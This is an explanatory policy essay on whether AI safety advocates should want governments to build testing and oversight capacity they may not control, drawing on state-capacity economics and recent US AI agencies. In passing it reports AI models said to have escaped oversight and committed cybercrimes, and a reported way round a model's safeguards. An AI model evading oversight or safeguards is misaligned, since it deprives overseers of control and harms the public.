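# Should AI safety advocates want a stronger or a weaker state when the government does not share their goals?

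## What state capacity is and why it divides safety advocates

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It depends on staff, expertise, information, money and working procedures. People who want governments to reduce the dangers of advanced AI have a practical reason to want it, since a government without it cannot test a dangerous model or check whether another country is keeping a treaty. They also have reason to fear it, because they do not choose who governs, and the same staff and data would help a government that wanted to race ahead with AI or use it against its own citizens.

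The problem arises even in routine budget requests. On 21 April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked the House Appropriations Committee for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the federal government's AI testing centre. The signatories included two safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI. Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion the year before, including $10 million for the centre. The signatories argued that a larger sum would serve "the AI Action Plan and other Administration priorities" under Donald Trump. Two years earlier, under Joe Biden, some of the same groups had joined a similar appeal for NIST's AI work, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced with more than 80 signatories. The request had barely changed, although a different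 administration would now direct the money.

The testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim that it had stopped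 publishing is too strong, because NIST lists a draft CAISSI guide to measuring how much AI increases its users' abilities, open for public comment until February 2027.

A safety group that distrusts the officials who now direct CAISI has reasons both to sign and to refuse the next letter asking for more funding. CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and a testing centre with so little money will miss things. But any new testers would answer to the same officials, who could suppress an awkward finding or use it against a company they disliked. If the group refuses to sign, though, a later government that wants to regulate may have no staff who know how to test a model.

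### Capacity, authority, discretion and scope

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, defines state capacity as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". The economists Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, trace the term to historical sociologists such as Charles Tilly, who used it to mean the power to raise revenue. They widen it to include the ability to implement a range of policies, which depends on, for example, competent tax auditors and trained judges. In their formal model, capacity only limits which policies a government can carry out, so the quality of the tax offices determines the highest rate it can collect, and whoever holds office chooses a rate up to that limit. For AI, the equivalents would be engineers who can find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen, secure computers to run the model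 on, and an established procedure for getting it from the company.

Money can buy some state capacity, but not all of it. Pahlka describes how Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a 2017 contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software. The team that ran the contest wanted to hire him, but personnel staff did not recognise the programming tools on his résumé as relevant experience. They rejected him and advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. He got the job after increasingly senior officials intervened. The Pentagon had funds, the legal power to hire and a willing candidate, and it still nearly failed to hire him.

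*Legal authority* is what the law permits a government body to do, whether or not it can do it well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, has the authority to keep advanced AI chips out of China but not enough capacity to do so. Smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of these chips there, often through shell companies, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) pointed out in a letter asking Congress to fund more enforcement officers. A group lobbying for the Bureau's budget has reason to stress the shortage of staff, but the smuggling cases come from the Justice Department.

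CAISSI has the opposite problem. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's duties as evaluating models under voluntary agreements and helping industry write voluntary standards. None of these duties lets the centre compel a company to hand over a model, or block the release of one that does badly in an evaluation. A president cannot supply that power alone. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable AI models ("frontier models") before release. A compulsory licence would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one, according to the legal analysis site Just Security.

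*Discretion* is an official's freedom to decide a case without fixed criteria, published reasons or ready review by a court. Officials can have wide discretion where the state has little capacity. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models and did not publish the order, the reason or the legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted. In another example, Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decide when AI developers and researchers may see the government's assessments of models, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The NSA has great technical skill for such work, but it is also habitually secretive.

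Francis Fukuyama (2004), in *The Imperative of State-Building*, distinguishes a state's *scope*, the functions and goals it takes on, from its *strength*, its ability to plan and execute policies and enforce laws. The two can vary independently, so a state that attempts a great deal may do it badly. Asking a safety group whether it wants a "stronger state" is therefore unclear until someone specifies which of the two is meant. The April letter for NIST asked for strength, in the form of more money for work the institute already did. A group could consistently sign that letter but refuse to sign the one that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others sent to the Senate the following September, which asked for more scope, in the form of binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits of AI models.

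State capacity does not determine what the people in office want. Janenova and Collins quote Fukuyama's later definition of governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, "regardless of whether that government is democratic or not". Fukuyama (2013), *What Is Governance?*, proposes measuring the quality of an executive on two scales, capacity and the autonomy of the bureaucracy from its political masters. Autonomy matters to anyone worried about who directs CAISSI, since an agency can gain staff and lose autonomy in the same year.

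### Mann's two kinds of state power

*The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), draws the distinction most relevant to the advocates' disagreement. *Despotic power* is the range of actions a state's elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its political decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, provided the person is at hand. Subjects of old empires were fairly safe once out of the ruler's sight, because the state lacked the means to find them. A modern democracy taxes income at source and can retrieve a great deal of information about everyone, but its leaders cannot simply seize their enemies' property. Because a state can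 be high or low in each kind of power, Mann's distinction gives four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, Persia) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Infrastructural power is close to what later writers call state capacity. Despotic power is broader than an official's discretion, though wide discretion at the top of a government is one form of it. An advocate who wants more testers and inspectors wants the state to gain infrastructural power without gaining despotic power. An advocate who opposes them fears that the state will end up with both, giving a ruler with few checks the means to reach everybody.

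Mann found that infrastructural power had grown over the long run of history while despotic power had only risen and fallen, so an increase in the first does not necessarily increase the second. He thought that despotism had somewhat reduced the infrastructural power of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and that Britain mobilised its society better in the Second World War than either. This favours the builders. But Mann also reasoned that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. Strong democracies have little power over dominant groups and much more over weak ones. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a 2018 article on American infrastructural power, adds that such power can be used for despotic ends, above all in wartime. Neither work gives a rate at which this happens. Mann's argument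 is comparative history on the scale of empires, so it can't be used to predict what thirty more engineers at CAISSI would do.

### Who the advocates are and what they fear

"Safety advocates" here means the people and organisations who press governments and companies to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. They are a varied group. The Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, which work on AI, signed the September letter to the Senate alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which have other main concerns. The signatories agreed that AI companies should not set their own safety rules. But they may fear different things most, and the value of a capable state depends a good deal on which danger one has in mind.

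Many safety advocates fear loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot correct or stop. The September signatories cited models that had escaped oversight and committed cybercrimes. Advocates with this fear have strong reason to want a government that can examine models before their developers deploy them, but also to fear one that can build such models quickly. Extra money for CAISSI would not necessarily improve testing for loss of control, because the centre's official description directs its risk evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

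That list suits people whose main worry is misuse by private actors, such as criminals who use AI to hack or terrorists who use it to learn chemistry. Almost any government wants to stop these people, whatever it thinks of regulation, so someone with this worry can support a bigger testing centre under officials they would not trust with much else. Both worries are now present in Congress, where the founders of a House caucus on AI safety named "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" as separate dangers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

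Other advocates most fear that a small group of people will use AI to dominate everyone else. If they fear that group will be the government, they can see state capacity as harmful. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank rather than a safety group, has described one way this could happen. If the White House vets models before release, it can hold up a company's revenue and so extract concessions. The early concessions may serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech. This is mainly an argument against authority and discretion, and a centre that tests models by voluntary agreement gives the government little such leverage. Its skilled staff would still make the leverage more effective if the government gained that authority later. Advocates who instead fear the leadership of an AI company have reason to want more state capacity, because a competent state is one of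 the few bodies that could restrain that leadership.

Few people hold only one of these fears. In an essay on AI in government, Americans for Responsible Innovation described both as dangers to a free society. AI surveillance could "supercharge state power", or criminals and rogue corporations could acquire advanced AI faster than public institutions and leave the state hollow. Two members of the same organisation may accept that both dangers are real and still disagree about a budget, because they disagree about which danger society is closer to.

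### How a government's goals can diverge

*Goal divergence* is the difference between what advocates and people in office want done with state capacity. It takes three forms, each with different consequences for the group considering the letter.

A government may be indifferent to AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone contrasts the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 with its successor, the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, where US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also genuinely serve what such a government does care about. Her examples include the ability to monitor AI's progress, which is also useful for economic policy and national security. When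 a government is indifferent, the most likely harm from added capacity is waste, so supporting it carries fairly little risk.

If a government wants the opposite of what safety advocates want, greater state capacity can harm their cause. CAISI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Advocates who want a treaty limiting frontier AI might, by supporting CAISI's budget, help fund the officials who will argue against one.

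A government may also share advocates' goals today and then be replaced. This happened to the AI Safety Institute in 2025. Its name and duties changed, but a taskforce it had set up to test AI models for national security risks survived, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The new administration also wanted that part of the institute's work. When advocates who face this risk decide whether to support an agency's budget, they need to consider who will inherit its staff, which is partly a guess about elections.

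The gap can also differ between parts of the government. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, to write the testing centre into law and authorise its funding, so a group that distrusts the White House may find more to like in Congress. The gap also varies by subject. The president's 2027 budget request sought $215 million more for BIS, whose 2026 budget Americans for Responsible Innovation put at $235 million. The group had long wanted more money for BIS and publicly commended the president for the request on 22 April, seven weeks before BIS's parent department sent Anthropic its unpublished order.

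## When it pays to leave a weak state to one's successors

A government in office has much the same problem as the safety groups. Its opponents may inherit whatever it builds and use it for their own ends, so it may prefer to leave them a weaker state. Economists have built formal models of when a government would gain by doing this. The models concern taxes rather than AI, but in them the answer depends on political turnover and on how strongly the two sides disagree.

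### A tax system left inefficient on purpose

In *Seignorage and Political Instability* (1989), Cukierman, Edwards and Tabellini sought to explain why some governments rely so heavily on seigniorage, the revenue from printing money. Between 1971 and 1982, it made up 28% of government revenue in Ghana and 2.5% in West Germany. Poor countries find it harder to run an efficient tax system, but reliance on seigniorage also varied widely among countries at similar levels of development. Cukierman and colleagues proposed that some governments deliberately keep tax collection inefficient. This limits how much the next government can raise, which a government may want if it expects to dislike its successor's spending.

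In the model, two parties, L and R, alternate in office. They agree on how much the government should spend but disagree about what it should buy. Each party wants two public goods in fixed proportions, and α measures how much the parties disagree about those proportions. At α = 0.5 they want the same mix, and their preferred mixes diverge as α approaches 1. The party in office loses power in the next period with probability π, the model's measure of turnover. It can change tax rates and spending immediately, but a reform of the tax system takes effect only in the next period, when the other party may be in charge.

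Suppose α = 0.8. Out of each dollar, L wants to spend 20 cents on the first good and 80 cents on the second, and R wants the reverse. When R governs, L therefore gets 20 cents' worth of the second good, a quarter of what it wanted. Extra amounts of the first good are no use to L without the second. A dollar that R spends is worth 25 cents to L, which is (1 − α)/α. Weighting the two possible outcomes by their probabilities gives the value that the party in office puts on a dollar of public spending in the next period:

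(1 − π) + π(1 − α)/α

If the party has a 0.1 chance of losing office, the expected value is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. If the chance is 0.5, the expected value falls to 0.625.

The party compares this value with what taxpayers would gain by keeping the money, since a worse tax system leaves more for private consumption. If it expects a dollar of future public spending to be worth nearly a full dollar, it makes the tax system as efficient as possible. If turnover and disagreement are both high enough, it prefers an inefficient system, even though repairs are free in the model. The threshold depends on how much people value private consumption and how much taxes distort the economy, so a value of 0.625 does not by itself determine which system the party prefers. Turnover and disagreement are both necessary, because a party certain of re-election builds the best system it can, however much it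 disagrees with its rival, and so does a party about to lose to a rival with the same tastes.

Cukierman and colleagues contrast their model, in which no government is tyrannical or corrupt, with earlier work by Brennan and Buchanan, who assumed a government that tries to collect as much revenue as possible. A safety advocate could likewise oppose a bigger agency without thinking badly of anyone in Washington, because a future government may disagree about what the agency is for. If two parties each have an equal chance of governing, an inefficient tax system may even raise the expected welfare of both, because it reduces the swings in what the government buys.

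### Evidence from national and local budgets

If the theory is right, countries with frequent changes of government and deep political divisions should rely more on printing money. Cukierman and colleagues tested this on 79 countries. They estimated each country's yearly chance of a change of government from its record of riots, repression, failed coups and economic performance. They then compared the countries' averages for 1971 to 1982, allowing for differences in income, farming, trade, urbanisation and industrialisation. A country whose yearly chance of a change was ten percentage points higher got about 1.8 percentage points more of its revenue from printing money (a coefficient of 0.184). This is a substantial difference, since the average country got 8.9% of its revenue this way.

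They had no good measure of disagreement, so they used the frequency of coups, reasoning that a coup usually brings a more radical change than an election does. The coefficient on coups was more than three times the one on regular changes of government. This fits the theory, though coups differ from elections in many other ways. They also tried income inequality as a measure in 37 countries, but it had no statistically significant effect.

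Causation could also run the other way, since inflation brings governments down. Cukierman and colleagues therefore used each country's instability in the 1960s to predict its instability in the 1970s, and the coefficient rose to 0.251. This helps rule out the possibility that inflation in the 1970s caused the instability, but not that some lasting feature of a country, such as weak courts, causes both unstable politics and poor tax collection for decades. They also noted that unstable countries may be too deadlocked to agree on any reform, but thought deadlock explained short bursts of money printing better than lasting differences between countries. However, a comparison of countries over a single period cannot distinguish a government that is unable to improve tax collection from one that prefers to keep it inefficient.

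Aisen and Veiga (2008), in *The political economy of seigniorage*, improved on this by following about 100 countries from 1960 to 1999 and comparing each with itself over time. One more change of cabinet in a year raised the share of revenue from printing money by 4.15 percentage points in the following year. The effect appeared only in developing countries and countries with high inflation, and it was weaker in democracies, so the results give little reason to expect the same behaviour in the United States. Aisen and Veiga also gave a simpler explanation that involves no plan to weaken a successor, which is that ministers who expect to lose their posts soon care less about future inflation.

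Swedish local government provides better evidence that politicians in a stable democracy plan for their opponents' arrival. Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, studied 277 municipalities between 1974 and 1994, all with the same legal rules and election dates. A council that borrows commits its successor to repaying the debt. Right-wing governments certain of defeat raised debt by 15% compared with those certain of staying, while left-wing governments certain of defeat cut it by 11% on the same comparison. Four earlier studies of American or international data had found no systematic pattern.

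The Swedish left wanted more public spending than its rivals did, so it left them money that would tempt them to spend. By the same logic, an administration that cared about AI safety might leave a well-staffed testing centre to an indifferent successor, hoping the successor would find it useful and keep it running. But this evidence concerns debt, and the study includes no case of a municipality weakening its tax office to hamper the next council.

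### Building for a common interest

Besley and Persson's model, unlike Cukierman and colleagues', includes times when both parties urgently need the same thing. The standard example is war, when both sides want an army whoever commands it. A dollar spent on the shared need is then worth α_H, which is more than 2. (This α measures the value of a public good and is unrelated to the α for disagreement above.) The chance that such a need arises is φ.

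At other times the government simply hands the revenue to its own supporters. They are half the population, so each dollar collected per head gives every supporter two dollars. The government loses office with probability γ, and its supporters then get nothing. The expected value to it of an extra dollar of future public funds is therefore

φα_H + (1 − φ)(1 − γ)2

A dollar left with taxpayers is worth 1, so the government builds tax-raising capacity only when this expression exceeds 1. Suppose φ = 0.1, α_H = 3 and γ = 0.7. The shared need contributes 0.3 and the handouts 0.54, which total 0.84, so the government builds nothing. If φ rises to 0.4, the total is 1.2 + 0.36 = 1.56, and the government builds even though it will still probably lose office. With α_H and γ unchanged, it builds whenever φ is above one in six. Even a government certain to lose office would build if φ were above one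 in three.

So a large enough common interest can justify building capacity even when the other side is likely to inherit it. But a government may also build it for a worse reason, to reward its own supporters. If φ is only 0.1 but the chance of losing office falls to 0.4, the total is 1.38, and 1.08 of that comes from the prospect of rewarding supporters. An administration that spends heavily on its AI agencies may be responding to a shared danger, or it may expect to stay in office long enough to benefit from them.

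Rules on how a government may use its capacity can also change the answer. A later version of the model, in Besley and Persson's *Pillars of Prosperity* (2010), adds political institutions that force the winner to share its handouts with the losing side. The table gives the results for α_H = 3. The last row has the same low φ and high turnover as the first, but the opposition must get 40% of any handouts, which is enough to make building capacity worthwhile.

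| Chance of a shared need (φ) | Chance of losing office (γ) | Opposition's share of handouts | Expected value | Does the government build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.56 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 40% | 1.13 | Yes |

If the winner had to share equally, turnover would not matter. Besley and Persson point out that without such a rule, when turnover is high, both groups would gain by building capacity and restricting handouts, but neither can credibly promise to respect the restriction. A weak state may be better for both sides than a strong one that the winner can use as it likes, as in the model of Cukierman and colleagues, but still be worse than a strong one with limits that hold.

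The evidence for the role of common interests is historical and fairly loose. Countries that spent more years at war between 1816 and 1975 tend to have stronger tax and legal systems today, though Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*, call their cross-country results preliminary. Britain introduced an income tax during the Napoleonic Wars, when its government raised 36% of national income in taxes. Besley and Persson have even less evidence on turnover. They knew of "no systematic evidence" that political stability leads governments to build capacity, and offered the case of England after 1688, where taxes rose to 20% of national income during more than 40 years of Whig dominance in parliament.

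### Whether an AI catastrophe is a common interest

An AI system that escaped human control and killed a large part of humanity would kill the governing party's voters too, so preventing this looks like the kind of shared need Besley and Persson had in mind. Many Americans seem to agree. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

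However, concern has become more partisan. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. The latest figures are 61% and 44%, so the gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Polarisation can evidently grow without concern falling on the less worried side.

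For an advocate, φ is the chance that whoever governs when the capacity is needed will want to use it against the danger, and none of these percentages measures that. Even war does not guarantee that they will want to. Galindo-Silva (2020), in *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, found that 62% of countries with an interstate dispute between 1946 and 2000 also had a civil war in that period. He changed the Besley and Persson model so that defeat by a foreign power could harm the government more than the opposition. In this version, an outside threat may unite or split a country, and it increases capacity only under some conditions.

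He illustrates both outcomes with Mexico. When Spain invaded in 1829, the factions paused their quarrels and Congress gave President Vicente Guerrero extraordinary powers, which he used to introduce the country's first national income tax since independence. The tax lasted two years. When the United States invaded in the 1840s, a Mexican general marched his reserve army on the capital to take power instead of reinforcing the border. That government raised money by mortgaging or selling Church property, partly because people did not trust it with funds. The second case gives reason to doubt that an AI emergency would produce agreement, since distrust of the people in office kept the state from building what it needed even though the danger was obvious.

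With AI, two governments may both want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about how, a difficulty that neither model of war includes. One might test models and delay the dangerous ones, while another might race to build powerful AI before China does because it sincerely believes this is safer. An advocate who thinks racing is the main danger would count the second government's use of state capacity as a loss. This resembles the model of Cukierman and colleagues more than the army in Besley and Persson's, because both sides want to spend but disagree about what to buy.

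The value of φ therefore depends on the danger. It is high for misuse by terrorists, which almost any government wants to stop. It is lower for loss of control, because officials may recognise the danger late or respond by racing. If the danger is a government using AI to entrench itself, there is no common interest, and this argument for building does not apply.

### A break-even calculation

A safety group deciding whether to support a larger agency can reduce the same considerations to a simpler calculation. With probability p, the officials who end up in charge use the agency as the group wishes, for a gain of B. Otherwise they use it as the group fears, for a loss of H. The expected result is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive only if p is greater than H/(B + H). For example, if B = 1 and H = 3, the break-even p is 0.75. A group that puts p at 0.5 then expects −1 from building the agency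 and 0 from not building it, so it should not sign the letter.

This reasoning assumes that a government without capacity does no harm. In Cukierman and colleagues' model, a government with a bad tax system spends less but also prints more money. Similarly, a government without people who understand frontier models can still issue crude orders about them, and the Commerce Department's unpublished order to Anthropic in June 2026 may be an example. If c is the expected harm from forceful action without expertise, and a competent agency would prevent that harm, then not building gives −c and the break-even p becomes (H − c)/(B + H). With c = 1.5, this is 0.375. The group still expects −1 from building but −1.5 from not building, so it should sign.

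The reversal assumes that c occurs under every government, because well-meaning officials who lack expertise also blunder. If only hostile governments cause c, the expected harm at even odds is 0.75, so not building is again the better choice, and c would have to exceed 2 to reverse the answer. A hostile government might also issue the same crude orders however many experts it employed, in which case c would occur either way and cancel out. An advocate who argues for capacity on these grounds needs evidence that expertise prevents bad orders, not just examples of bad orders.

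### Advocates outside government

The models describe parties in power, but safety advocates are mostly out of power. For a party in opposition, the formula of Cukierman and colleagues becomes π + (1 − π)(1 − α)/α, because a change of government now brings in its own side. With α = 0.8 and a 0.1 chance of change (π), the party in office values a dollar of future public spending at 0.925 and the opposition values it at 0.325. At even odds, both value it at 0.625. So a group that distrusts the present administration has more reason to support capacity when it expects a change of government soon. This holds only for capacity that becomes available after the change, since an engineer who starts this year works for the present administration first.

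Outsiders also have less control over the state's capacity than a government does. A government can weaken its tax offices by underfunding them, but a safety group that refuses to sign a letter supporting an agency's funding probably won't change the appropriation much. The group's opponents lobby too, and, as the political scientist Terry Moe argued, they often help shape the agencies they tried to prevent. The group may have more influence over an agency's rules than over its size.

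High turnover might make such rules easier to obtain. In the model in *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009), frequent changes of power encourage social groups to compromise, which reduces the distortions that politics causes. This contradicts the common view that a stable ruling group governs better, although distortions in the model still shrink the longer one group actually stays in power. Two parties that each expect to be out of office soon might both accept limits on what CAISSI can do with a company's AI model. The models of Cukierman and colleagues and of Besley and Persson do not allow for such a bargain.

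They also do little to distinguish between kinds of capacity. Cukierman and colleagues' model has only one kind. Besley and Persson model two, the capacity to tax and the legal capacity that supports markets, and find that a government with no reason to improve its tax offices may still invest in courts, because courts raise its own supporters' incomes whoever governs. For AI, B and H differ between a laboratory that tests whether models can help with pathogens and a large government computing centre that could train new models. A group could reasonably support the laboratory and oppose the computing centre. But in Besley and Persson's model the two kinds of capacity reinforce each other, since better courts raise incomes, which makes taxation more rewarding. An AI capacity that looks harmless may similarly increase the value of a more dangerous one.

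A more serious objection from advocates who fear domination is that state capacity may affect turnover. In an extension of their model, Besley and Persson let the government pay an army to reduce its chance of losing power. When no common need exists and public revenue is low relative to wages, the government leaves its opponents alone. At higher revenue it represses them because there is more to keep, and at still higher revenue the opposition fights back, leading to civil war. More revenue makes holding power more valuable, whether it comes from better tax offices or from oil. If AI also made repression cheaper, even odds at the next election would be a poor guide to the odds at later ones.

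Averages are misleading when losses are permanent. If each of the next four presidential terms has an even chance of a hostile government, the chance of at least one is 94%. An agency that a hostile government could use once to do irreversible damage is much riskier than p = 0.5 suggests. The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophic danger that only a capable state could stop. If it had an even chance of arising in each term, it would be 94% likely to arise within four, and a government that waited until then to start hiring testers might well be too late.

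## The argument for building capacity before agreeing on its use

If a testing laboratory takes years to set up, a government cannot wait to start until everyone agrees on what the laboratory is for. Two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, have made a detailed case for starting anyway. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now and meanwhile build up their ability to regulate it well. They call this optionality because it keeps many courses of action open, and radical because they would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. Their argument has four premises:

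1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. Some government oversight of a technology with such military importance is inevitable.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will be too late.

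### What Winter and Bullock would build

| Measure | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Companies send sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest. Auditors later check whether companies follow their own safety plans. |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees of AI companies can report serious dangers to a federal office without retaliation, even if nobody has broken a law. |
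| Evaluations | Congress gives the federal testing centre a legal basis, more money and a wider mandate. The government also subsidises independent testers. |
| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and can make compliance a condition of grants and contracts. |
| Hiring | Agencies recruit more experts than they currently need, and may keep a reserve corps of outside experts for emergencies. |

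Most of this would take companies little effort. Under a reporting rule that BIS proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have sent the agency one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

A duty to report is legal authority rather than state capacity in the strict sense, and one of Winter and Bullock's other proposals would add discretion. They want an agency, rather than Congress, to define "frontier model", because a statutory definition goes out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated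 the threshold quickly. But whoever writes the definition also decides which companies the rules cover, and an advocate who distrusts the White House may not want its appointees to make that choice.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Earlier writers on AI safety often favoured such powers because a government might have to act within days against an escaped AI system or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen. Winter and Bullock became warier of them as AI grew more capable. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, where in their view the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for a lawful negotiating position. Yet in a real emergency, one might also want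 a president to be able to cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model.

### Testing the premises

Winter and Bullock do not defend their forecast of transformative AI, though they mention that AI already writes most of the code for new systems at some leading companies. In a July restatement, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only that transformative AI might arrive within about 15 years. This weaker claim is enough for the argument if building capacity has little downside. Winter and Bullock reason that a programme with a 95% chance of wasting its money and a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify its cost a thousand times over.

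That calculation leaves out harm. Suppose success is worth 100 and has a 5% chance, but there is a 2% chance that a hostile government uses what the programme built, doing 300 worth of harm. The expected result is 5 − 6 = −1, before subtracting the money spent. Higher stakes multiply the loss as well as the gain, so the importance of AI cannot by itself justify building capacity. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but there they are mainly concerned with harm to innovation.

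The premise about uncertainty matters more to the argument. Winter and Bullock use it to argue against strict rules now, because governments have often regulated new technologies badly before they understood them. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Uncertainty is a good reason to gather information first, but a weaker reason to postpone restrictions if one of the possible outcomes is irreversible. An advocate who is confident that frontier AI is too dangerous to build will reject the premise altogether. Winter and Bullock reply that such a person should still support their measures, since a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future. This is a reasonable argument for building capacity, but it does not oblige anyone to support postponing restrictions.

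Who will be in office is also uncertain, though the essay does not list this among its premises. In finance, an option cannot be worth less than nothing to its holder, who is free not to use it, but it can easily be bad for somebody else. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's announcement of the essay, describes the aim as preserving the ability of "democratic governments" to make good decisions. The governments would hold the options, and the safety groups that lobbied for those options would have to live with how the governments used them.

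Winter and Bullock argue that oversight is inevitable by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy as many nuclear weapons as they liked. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will not leave it to the market either, whatever they now believe about regulation. Refusing to build capacity would then make oversight less competent without preventing it. In the break-even calculation above, their argument implies that c, the harm from forceful action without expertise, is substantial whoever governs.

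Within two months, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic supported part of this argument. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the order came from an administration firmly opposed to AI regulation and effectively banned the two models worldwide. It followed a 24-hour scramble over a reported way round the models' safeguards, and public access to one of them did not return for 18 days. Rasser blames the lack of any trusted process for checking such a report and choosing a proportionate remedy. The government had imposed this control without a consensus on federal AI regulation, and legislation had not become any likelier. In September, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, still found such a consensus almost unimaginable that year.

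Some oversight does seem hard to avoid. But to conclude that the only choice is between competent and incompetent oversight, we need two further assumptions. The first is that capacity does not affect how much the government intervenes. A White House with a good testing laboratory might intervene more often because it has more findings to act on. The second, on which the break-even calculation also depended, is that competent oversight would replace the crude kind. The Commerce Department already had a testing centre when it sent Anthropic the order. Rasser notes that senior Pentagon officials had publicly attacked the company and its chief executive that spring, and that an observer could reasonably suspect animosity. If animosity was the motive, more testers would not have changed the outcome. Rasser says his case does not depend on the motive, because even sound evidence needs an orderly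 process, but he also asks for more than expertise. He wants a new agency with a statutory basis, its own emergency remedies and protection from capture by industry or politicians.

"Oversight" is also broad enough to include the government running AI development itself. Winter and Bullock discuss a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will take over the development of transformative AI in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They think good alternatives would make such a project less likely, and that if it happened anyway, a better-prepared government would run it better. Advocates whose greatest fear is a race to build AI would not be reassured by the government running that race better.

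The lead-time premise is the most secure of the four. Hiring scarce experts, building secure testing facilities and drafting workable legal powers all take time. Pahlka's account of the Pentagon nearly failing to hire Jack Cable shows how slow hiring can be, and Winter and Bullock add that private salaries can be many times what a government pays. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, also calls for rebuilding federal expertise immediately.

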